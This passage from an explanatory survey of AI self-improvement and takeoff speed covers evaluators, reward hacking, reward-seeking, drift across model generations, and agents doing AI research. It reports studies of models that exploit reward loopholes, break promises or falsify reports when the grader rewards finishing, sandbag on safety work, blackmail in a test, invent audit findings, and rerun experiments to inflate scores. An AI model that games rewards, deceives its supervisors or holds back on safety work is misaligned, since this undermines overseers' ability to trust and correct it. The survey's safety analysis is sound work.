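They find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluators are strongest, though they describe this as a pattern across the literature, not a measured law. FunSearch is an example with a strong evaluator. It had a language model write programs that a computer could score automatically, and it found new constructions for an open problem in mathematics. Language models used as judges are weaker evaluators. They agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour longer answers and their own writing.

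Question B illustrates why self-assessment is unreliable. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, rewards based on a model's confidence gave the most undeserved credit to the mistakes it was surest of. In another, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. New information per revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly rephrased what they had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart their progress.

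The ranking has exceptions. Chen and colleagues also cite a method that improves a model's programming by training it on its own unchecked samples, generated with its least likely words excluded. Excluding those words is a crude form of evaluation, so the model isn't quite learning from nothing. Self-agreement was also a good enough reward for Pu and colleagues' solver, as long as the filter on its training data was on. A weak evaluator may therefore be good enough for one part of a loop if a strong one controls another.

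A stronger evaluator usually covers fewer tasks. A proof checker can't be used to judge whether a theorem is interesting, and a test suite can't be used to judge whether a research project was worth starting. AI research includes tasks that these tools can check and tasks that they can't, so a self-improvement loop that works well for making code faster may not work for choosing what to study.

### How outside information gets in

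Schaul (2024) makes the optimistic case in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. It argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if its feedback is informative and aligned with what people want, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing resources. Under these conditions, learning through language could take the agent far beyond its initial data, limited only by time and gradual drift from the intended goals.

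R-Zero fails the first two conditions, since its labels become less accurate and its questions repeat. But Schaul's feedback condition assumes that most of the difficulty is already solved. If a closed system had reliable feedback on everything that mattered, its ability to judge outputs could always stay ahead of its ability to generate them. Zenil's exemption for formal environments amounts to the same condition, so Schaul and Zenil disagree mainly about how many useful tasks can meet it.

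Developers can also keep the gap open by giving the judge information that the solver lacks. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks without a single right answer, such as summaries and plans. A questioner reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so it is no more capable than the solver was at the start, but it reads the same article and lists grading criteria. The solver sees only the task and has to find what it needs with a search tool. This works only if the criteria depend on information in the article that the task doesn't reveal.

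| Starting model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |

All three models improved in every round, and by the end two of them outperformed versions trained on about 9,000 tasks from existing collections. When the questioner was frozen, the gains stopped after the first round. Kwan and colleagues call the method "data-free" because it needs no existing tasks, but it does use the encyclopedia. Every model also gained less in the third round than in the first, so three rounds don't show that the improvement would last.

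A small amount of human data can help too. Yu and colleagues added 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions to an R-Zero-style loop. The questioner saw up to five of them as examples, and the solver trained on them alongside the generated questions. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the average score was 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with 1% of the collection and 56.7 with 5%. A different method that used the entire collection scored 56.0. The smaller model scored lower with 5% (50.7) than with the method that used the entire collection (54.3). Scores still plateaued, but later than with R-Zero. Yu and colleagues also changed how the solver's questions were chosen, so the human examples may not explain all of the improvement.

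A model can also get new information through tools. *Dr. Zero* (Yue and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to use a search engine on questions it writes itself, and reports results that match or exceed those of strong systems trained on human-made questions. Experiments and users can give a model facts that it could not compute from old data, such as whether a new material is stable or whether a program does what its buyer needed.

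The sceptical argument holds for a model that learns only by imitating or agreeing with itself, but AI companies have no reason to limit their systems in this way. Their systems can run code, check proofs, read documents and get feedback from users. Takeoff speed depends on how long these outside checks take. Suppose each round of improvement needs 1,000 checks. If each one involves running a program for a tenth of a second, the round takes less than two minutes. If each check is a week-long laboratory experiment and the laboratory can run 100 at once, the round takes ten weeks, however fast the model runs.

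## Keeping improvement aimed at the intended goal as models grow

Checks that are fast and use few resources let a loop run for many rounds, but training can still go wrong in any round. It can fail numerically, with the error suddenly shooting up, or it can run smoothly and make the model better at something its developers didn't want.

### Keeping large training runs stable

Engineers call a sudden jump in the error a loss spike. One cause is a step that is too long for the shape of the ground. If the penalty is ½cx², where c measures how sharply the ground curves, a training step of size α gives

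x_new = (1 − αc)x.

With α = 0.1 and c = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the model overshoots the valley floor but lands closer to it. If training then reaches a region where c is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and the model lands further away. Engineers limit the damage by capping the length of the gradient and starting a run with small steps. If the loss spikes badly, they go back to a saved checkpoint and skip the data that came just before the spike.

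Larger models also need different step sizes. Each unit of a neural network adds up its weighted inputs. Suppose the inputs are all about 1, and a training step moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum. The output of a unit with 1,000 inputs then rises by about 1, and that of a unit with 10,000 inputs rises by about 10. Dividing the larger unit's step size by ten removes the difference. Scaling rules like this let developers tune the settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one.

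A model can get better at the wrong thing while its training curve looks normal, which makes this problem harder to notice than a loss spike.

### When the score and the goal part

A proxy is a measure used in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in a way the developers did not intend, without doing the task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists everyday examples, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program or training on the test set.

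A proxy can be accurate at first and misleading later. Suppose a model learns to write reports, and a judge scores them. Longer reports are more useful up to a point, after which the extra words are padding. If x is the length in hundreds of words, let

usefulness = 8x − x² and score = 8x − ½x²,

because the judge notices only half the harm that length does.

| Length in words | Usefulness | Judge's score |
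|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 14 |
| 400 | 16 | 24 |
| 600 | 12 | 30 |
| 800 | 0 | 32 |

Training on the score keeps making the reports longer, from 200 words to 800, even though added length makes them worse after 400 words. Chen and colleagues describe research by Gao and colleagues that found this pattern with learned reward models. As training raised the score, true quality rose to a peak and then fell.

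The gap can open much faster when the training tasks contain a loophole. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole that let it score well without solving them. Its training score reached nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. On problems without the loophole, its score peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and was zero after two.

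To see how the update direction changed, the researchers computed the cosine between the leading directions of each weight matrix's total change at step 20 and at step 80. The cosine averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in the run with reward hacking. In a few layers of the reward-hacking run, it was below 0.1.

The paper treats this drift as the more fundamental cause of reward hacking, but the drift could also be a result of it. Exploiting a loophole is a new skill, and learning a new skill can change the direction of the updates. The training score levelled off at around step 50, so the two checkpoints lie on either side of the switch to exploiting the loophole. A later pair of checkpoints might have shown a steady direction again, towards better use of the loophole. The measure would also miss cases like the padded reports, where the direction never changes.

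The proposed remedy starts with a short period of supervised training on clean data. For each weight matrix, the researchers keep the K leading directions in which this training moves the layer's output, and store them in a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replace every gradient G with

U Λ Uᵀ G,

where Λ gives more weight to the stronger directions. Uᵀ G measures how much of the gradient lies along each trusted direction, and the update discards the rest. The table gives the model's score on problems without the loophole.

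| Method | Best score | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Preference for flatter regions | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

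The constraint clearly delayed the hacking, but the results for K = 5 and K = 10 may look better than they are. Two passes take about 190 steps, judging by the batch settings, and the paper reports that these versions avoided the loophole until step 200. Only the K = 1 version avoided it for all 400 steps, and its best score was slightly lower than that of the looser versions.

The method also needs clean examples, which could be a serious drawback for a self-improving system. The trusted directions come from problems with known answers, and a new ability may need a direction that can't be found from any of those problems.

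Models differ in how easily they learn reward hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four kinds of training environment without being told to. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless they were instructed to look for exploits. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized reward hacking to new problems much more readily.

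### How training selects a model's aims

A model's aim here means what its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. Developers do not write that aim into the model. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely, along with whatever habits or reasoning produced them.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows its account of this process from population genetics. How common a behaviour becomes depends on how common it was before reinforcement learning and on its selective advantage, which is how much it helps an attempt score well. In a simple version, each training step multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a constant. If the constant is 1.02, a behaviour found in 1% of attempts takes about 230 steps to reach half of them. A behaviour found in one in a million attempts takes about 700, so being 10,000 times rarer only triples the time. In practice, chance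 matters more for the rare behaviour, since training can't reward it until it turns up in some attempt.

The report applies the same idea to reward. Average reward should rise in proportion to the spread of rewards among attempts at the same problem, and stop rising when every attempt scores the same. When the rule's one constant was fitted to a single run, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This is good support for treating training as selection, at least for the kinds of behaviour developers already score.

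Selection can also favour reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and acts on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish this from reward hacking. A boat-racing program that spun in circles to collect points was reward hacking, even though it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model might solve a problem honestly, but only because it expects a grader to catch any cheating.

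Behaviour alone cannot reveal the difference as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models had learned about the grader. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two.

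In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when its documents described a grader that rewards honesty. Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on the grader, which is dangerous wherever the grader is mistaken or absent.

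Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their preferences among the other parties changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that the honesty result held in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

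In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a range of tasks, for the effect to appear, but this is a guess.

Theory gives some reason to think the range of tasks matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety can let it dominate even if it starts out very rare.

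A simple calculation illustrates the size of this selection effect. Suppose 1% of attempts at each kind of task use a trick that works only on that kind, and one in a million use reward-seeking, which works on every kind. Training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step on which a strategy works multiplies its odds by 1.02.

| Kinds of task | Steps on each | Reward-seeking compared with the trick, at the end |
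|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | About 5,500 to 1 |

This generously assumes that success on one kind of task makes reward-seeking equally more likely on all the others. The bigger gap in the argument is that trying to do what the user asked also works on every kind of task, so variety favours it just as much. The two strategies get different scores only when the grader rewards something the user did not want. If that happens on 5% of the 1,000 steps, reward-seeking gains on honest effort by a factor of about 2.7, and if it happens on 20%, by a factor of about 52. Grader accuracy therefore seems at least as important as task variety.

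Even perfect graders would not remove reward-seeking, because seeking reward and pursuing the intended goal would then earn the same reward. Højmark and colleagues make this point about the usual remedy of adding more training examples. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several related motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward on the current task, so a test built for reward-seeking could miss them.

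### Models that might hold back on safety research

A change of aim could also lower a model's score if the model started "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing worse than it can. OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that it "would likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging by the model. The news outlet Transformer covered this risk when OpenAI launched the model.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. This is one researcher's suspicion rather than a measured result, and OpenAI's own evaluations suggest that Astra is better aligned than earlier models.

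Selection for high scores alone would not explain why a model would hold back, because holding back on a graded task loses points. Training would have to reward some other trait that had this side effect. If AI systems did safety work at, say, half the rate of comparable capabilities work, research on controlling AI could fall behind just as the rest of the loop sped up.

### A stable loop with an outdated question

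A self-improvement loop can have an accurate evaluator, varied data and steady gains, and still be aimed at a question that is no longer worth asking. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in".

Suppose one routine takes up 40% of a model's training time, and an AI system works on making it faster. The first doubling of speed cuts total training time by 20%. By the time the routine is 52 times as fast, it takes up only about 1.3% of the remaining training time, and another doubling saves about 0.6%. The speed test still correctly records a doubling, but the system would now do more good by working on almost anything else.

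Reward hacking and falling variety show up in numbers that the loop already tracks. If a metric still works but no longer matters, those numbers would look healthy, and even an agent that can detect when its own metric has failed may miss the problem.

The evidence for frame lock-in is scattered. Chen and colleagues describe agents that rediscovered the right answer in a physics simulation but defended a mechanism their own data contradicted. In another experiment, agents that could see records of earlier failures made faster progress on open-ended tasks, but the records could keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier approach.

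Better judges would solve part of the problem. In the SoundnessBench benchmark, models assess 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and all twelve leading models tested were too optimistic. Developers can measure this kind of error and train models to avoid it. However, a judge can only choose among the proposals it receives, and the better research question may not be among those they address.

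Frame lock-in would make takeoff look faster than it is, because the score keeps rising while each gain contributes less to the next model. The lock-in needn't last, though, since anyone who timed the whole training run again in the example would see that the routine no longer mattered.

### Whether small shifts add up over generations

Small shifts in aim can add up because each new model starts from what the last one produced. If the aim is represented as an arrow that turns 5 degrees per generation, always the same way, it is at right angles to its original direction after 18 generations. If each turn is instead in a random direction in a space with many dimensions, the arrow is typically only about 21 degrees off by then.

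A grader with a consistent flaw would push every generation the same way, but with no outside standard, chance may play a larger part. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a two-billion-parameter Qwen model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, for answers to questions that were mostly about itself. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet some ended with the model claiming human-like feelings, and others with it expressing political loyalty or producing strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it covers single training runs, not successive generations of models.

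*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives direct evidence that traits pass from one model to another. It examines a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. This model had some unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Both came largely from the teacher model that had written its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did.

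One generation of models may also influence the next indirectly, through what people write about it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards but did not demonstrate it. This training could make a model hack either more or less.

Developers can check each generation and correct it. If the direction of improvement turns 5 degrees the same way each generation, and each correction removes a share c of the total error, the error left after correction settles at 5(1 − c)/c degrees.

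| Share of the error removed each generation | Where the remaining error settles |
|---|---|
| None | It keeps growing |
| 10% | 45 degrees |
| 50% | 5 degrees |
| 90% | About 0.6 degrees |

So corrections do not have to be perfect to stop the shifts from compounding, but developers have to compare each model with the original goal. Suppose each generation shifts by 5 degrees and a check can detect only errors above 12 degrees. The check will never detect the 5-degree difference between one model and the next, but if developers compare each model with the original goal, it will detect the 15-degree error in the third generation. Switching to a different teacher, as Engels and Nanda did, helps for a similar reason, but it requires a teacher without the trait, and in a closed line of successors the only teacher is the previous generation.

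AI systems can do some of the checking. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. But under the first two reward designs, the auditor itself learned to hack its reward by inventing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, and including models without hidden behaviours kept false alarms low.

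The researchers knew what a good audit should find because they had planted the hidden behaviours, but nobody has that knowledge for an unplanned shift in a model's goals. A reward-seeking model may also behave well during an audit because it recognises that it is being audited. Correction can work in principle, but it is uncertain whether the checks will detect the shifts that matter.

Thorough checks also take time. In the earlier example of 49 generations, each built in 10% less time than the last, building took about ten months in total. A one-week check after every generation would bring the total to about 21 months. By the end, each model would take less than five hours to build and a week to check, so developers in a hurry would have a strong reason to shorten the checks or skip them.

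## Where AI agents get stuck when they improve AI systems

In most of the loops described so far, people wrote the training program and the model supplied the data or the scores. AI companies now also use agents, which are language models that run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent can write the training program, launch it and change it if the results are poor.

An AI agent improving an AI system can make two kinds of change. Local search keeps the plan and adjusts details such as the step size or the format of the data. Rethinking replaces the plan with a different training method, a different source of data or a different question. Local search can find the best version of the current plan, but finding a better plan takes rethinking.

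Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, divide an agent's shortfall in the same way:

best possible score − score reached = (best possible score − best score the plan allows) + (best score the plan allows − score reached).

If the best possible score is 80, but the agent's plan can reach at most 60 and the agent scores 55, better tuning can recover at most 5 of the 25 missing points.

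### Agents that train other models

Post-training is the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The PostTrainBench benchmark gives an agent one GPU and ten hours to raise a small raw model's score on a test. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. An agent tested in September 2025 scored 9.9%.

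Lim and colleagues went through the logs of 1,338 runs because a final score doesn't show whether an agent tuned well or planned well. Agents mostly started with a habitual method. Claude Code usually retrained all of a model's weights, while Codex CLI usually trained a small set of added weights. This difference held for all 28 combinations of test and raw model. Agents rarely changed their approach afterwards. Only 74 of 3,557 steps from one training run to the next (2.1%) switched to a different method, data source or sequence of stages. On a competition mathematics test where scores stayed close to zero, even the agent that switched most often did so only 10.6% of the time.

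Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable executors, which seems generous given that, by their own count, 438 of the 1,338 agent runs never started training a model. The 2.1% figure would be more informative alongside one for people working under the same limits. The agent runs that did train a model had time for about six training runs each, and a person who had spent three of those on one method might well stay with it too.

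In more informative follow-up experiments, one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, worked with a journal of past experiments, a library of training know-how and a second agent that diagnosed each new version of the model. The table gives average scores over three runs per test.

| | School mathematics | Programming | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 10.8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 64.7 | 32.0 | 3.3 |
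| Opus 4.6 with the extra help | 77.3 | 62.8 | 5.6 |
| Developer's own version | 88.7 | 66.5 | 33.3 |

The help nearly closed the gap in programming but barely narrowed it in competition mathematics. The agent accepted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On the programming test, the agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

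More compute didn't change this. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On the competition test, 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer out of 30, which could easily be luck.

The researchers then restarted a finished run on each test from the middle and told the agent to switch to a particular method. All three restarted runs beat the originals, by up to 17.44 points. When the researchers told the agent only to reconsider its plan, without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed the plan every time.

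Lim and colleagues conclude that agents lack "the decision to reopen a committed strategy". But their instruction also gave the agent a good alternative, chosen by people who could see how the original run had gone. The agent may instead have lacked the judgement to tell a promising alternative from a poor one. There were also only three such comparisons, and Opus 4.6 is now an old model. The researchers rejected newer models because their results varied too much or because the models trained on the test questions.

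### Research questions without a score

On PostTrainBench, an agent can at least see how well it is doing, but in much research someone has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had researchers who wrote that paper grade the result as they would a conference submission.

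The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra money for GPUs. One research question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. The agent reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

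The agents' first ideas were good, and both graders recognised them as close to their own early approaches. The trouble began when those ideas produced bad results. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches to building a detector and discarded them all within 14 hours, mostly because of results on small or artificial datasets. With over 100 hours left, it began arguing that no such detector could exist. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

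This agent dropped ideas too early, while the agents in the post-training study held on to theirs too long. Both errors could come from misjudging how much a single result proves. Suppose a new training method adds 2 points, but random variation changes the score of any one run by about 3. Comparing one run with the method to one run without it will make the method look useless or harmful about 32% of the time. With ten runs of each, that falls to about 7%. An agent that gave every such idea one small trial would throw away about a third of the good ones, and telling it to switch plans more often would make this worse.

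Two projects are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also asked the agent for a paper and gave it no way to report failure, which may have encouraged the negative result. However, a rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way. The main difference was that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for testing its best candidate.

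### Rediscovering a known method

A third design keeps the open-ended search but adds back a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method people had recently published that the agents had never seen. SDPO has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours.

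GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. This may understate the model's ability, since Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs and reported the best result, a form of reward hacking that Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". With the same 3 points of random variation per run, the best of ten runs of a method that doesn't help will score about 4.6 points above the method's true average. A local search guided by such scores can keep recording progress indefinitely without improving the system.

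Owen and Bye's most useful finding is that agents fell short of a published result even when they already knew the method behind it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably read the SDPO paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any agent, but still scored below the paper. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 did not match the paper's result even when given its text. These agents therefore had trouble with execution as well as with finding the right direction.

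The broadest test so far also mixes the two skills. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports how 13 models did on 45 tasks from across AI development, each with a working baseline and up to 12 hours on a powerful GPU. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier. On pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. A perfect score is sometimes impossible, so these percentages don't show how the agents compare with people. Yi and Gosai list stopping early and testing the wrong ideas among the common failures.

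### Corrections that overshoot

An agent can also keep revising its plan without making progress. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a model that looks for symptoms in clinical text. The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, swung between 100% and zero from one version to the next. The swings were worst for the rarest symptom, brain fog after Covid, which appeared in 3% of cases. One version was 95% accurate but missed every case of brain fog.

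Such swings happen easily when a condition is rare. A test set of 200 records would contain only six cases of brain fog, so each one caught or missed would change the measured sensitivity by 17 percentage points. The MGH group added a guiding agent to correct the system whenever it became too cautious, but each correction went too far the other way, which made the swings worse. The one-parameter model also overcorrected when its feedback was strongly negative.

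Letting the process finish and then having another agent pick the best version fixed the collapse. This method can't deliver anything better than the best version the system found, and it needs a test good enough to identify that version. The system changed only written instructions, never a model's weights, so this study bears less directly on AI research than the others do.

### Loops that got past a plateau

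Local search can produce real discoveries when each attempt takes few resources. Google's AlphaEvolve works this way, automatically scoring each changed program and keeping the best ones. According to the overview *Recursive Self-Improvement*, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method, and made a routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. If that routine took 5% of training time, the whole run would be about 1% shorter. A simpler system called autoresearch ran about 700 experiments on the code for training a small language model and found about 20 improvements that held up. Together they cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

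In some AI systems, people design the search process, but *Organon* (2026) lets the agent revise it, for instance by changing what information its workers receive. One run on a geometry problem went 35 attempts without a new record until the agent began to set each attempt's computing time according to how much its predecessor had needed. Another run was stuck for 41 attempts until the agent showed its workers the code of the strongest rival solutions. In both cases progress followed a specific change to the search process, though either plateau might have ended anyway. The paper also reports seven runs in which all the progress came after the first revision. This is weaker evidence, because the agents always made their first revision within eight attempts, which left little time for progress beforehand.

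*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on this kind of gain. A scaffold is the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions. Rewriting it helps as long as each rewrite widens the range of solutions the system can reach. Once rewrites stop widening that range, the score levels off at or below a fixed ceiling. The result does not show how high the ceiling is, but it suggests measuring whether the range is still widening.

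The best evidence that an agent can rethink its approach comes from *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), the system that came to treat its own internal score as unreliable. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same human-written training setup. One reran the baseline, and the other seven tried different changes. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search policy for the next round. Agents that specialised and built on each other's unfinished work had done badly, because errors accumulated along with the improvements.

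| Round | What the system tried | Best internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-written setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining the gains | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Changes that should carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round three, the agents raised the model's internal score on equations, its weakest subject, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. When they then trained with less emphasis on equations, the internal score for equations fell and the leaderboard score didn't, so equations had not been limiting the leaderboard score. The next policy was to seek changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. The final score ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

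Shi and colleagues see this as a loop revising the rules of its own search. The system did change its target in response to evidence, which the agents in the post-training study almost never did. But people had already set rules that it could not edit. These required it to treat the leaderboard as the final authority, watch the gap between the two scores, and try other kinds of change after two rounds without improvement. The system itself discovered only which subject had misled it and what to do instead. The researchers have run the campaign only once, and since the system consulted the leaderboard every round, part of the last gain of 0.01 may be luck.

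Those rules resemble the remedy Lim and colleagues propose, an explicit choice to "continue or switch" after every evaluation. Rethinking also becomes more valuable as experiments get slower. At five minutes each, 700 experiments take about 58 hours on one GPU. In weekly rounds of eight, they would take about 88 weeks, so a system that trains large models can't rely on trying everything.

### Execution and the choice of direction

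Many researchers say that AI is automating the execution of research while people still choose its direction. This view predates today's agents. AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) said that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues divide what AI still lacks into checking whether a result is right and choosing what deserves evaluation. Better evaluators would help with the first but might not help with the second.

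AI companies report that their systems now need less human direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes Sol doing the work from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page safety report doesn't mention Sol's part. The Decoder also reports Anthropic's statement that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That percentage can mislead because some decisions matter much more than others. In the earlier example, the choice of plan was one of perhaps dozens of decisions, but it accounted for 20 of the 25 missing points.

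Results from outside the companies only loosely fit the split between execution and choosing a direction. Agents given the right method failed to match its results, so they still have trouble with execution. They also proposed sensible hypotheses at the start of a project, so they have some ability to choose a direction. They did worst midway through, when they had to decide whether a bad result meant the idea was wrong or only that the experiment was flawed.

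Even this weakness may not last. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly trimmed the length of training, while Fable introduced new ideas. In a similar contest for small language models, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits people with the deep contributions, such as a new optimiser that cut training time by 21%. Kirgis and colleagues supported their case with an experiment in which leading models failed to get better at a complex board game over 30 attempts. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, has since found that three newer models improve substantially over ten attempts. One board game is weak evidence about research, but it is relevant to whether agents can learn from their own failures.

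The split would be wrong about direction if agents could succeed where they failed in these studies. One test would be to restart many half-finished training runs and compare the agent's choice to continue or switch with an expert's. If the agent's choices led to equally good models on tasks it had not trained for, people would no longer be needed for that decision. Shadow evaluations could test larger decisions. The evidence would be authors starting to accept agents' papers on a few dozen unpublished questions, with logs showing that agents abandoned a failed approach and succeeded with another. A score on a fixed benchmark could not show whether agents can choose a direction, because whoever wrote the benchmark has already chosen it.

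Until then, the more human attention the weakness takes to correct, the more it slows a takeoff. In the post-training study, one instruction per ten-hour run was enough. If each instruction took an expert half an hour, one expert could steer 16 runs in a working day, and human direction would hardly slow the loop. In the shadow evaluations, reviewing one paper took an expert days. At that rate, a company running thousands of research agents would have far too few experts to review their work.

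## When a research feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

An obstacle that makes every step of a self-improvement loop 50% longer only delays a fast takeoff, but one that makes each step longer than the last can prevent it. A simple model of how research effort turns into better software helps distinguish these two kinds of obstacle.

The model comes from the economics of innovation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates because of better software, without more computing hardware.

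### The returns model

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. The model has two equations:

S = R^r

monthly research effort = k × S

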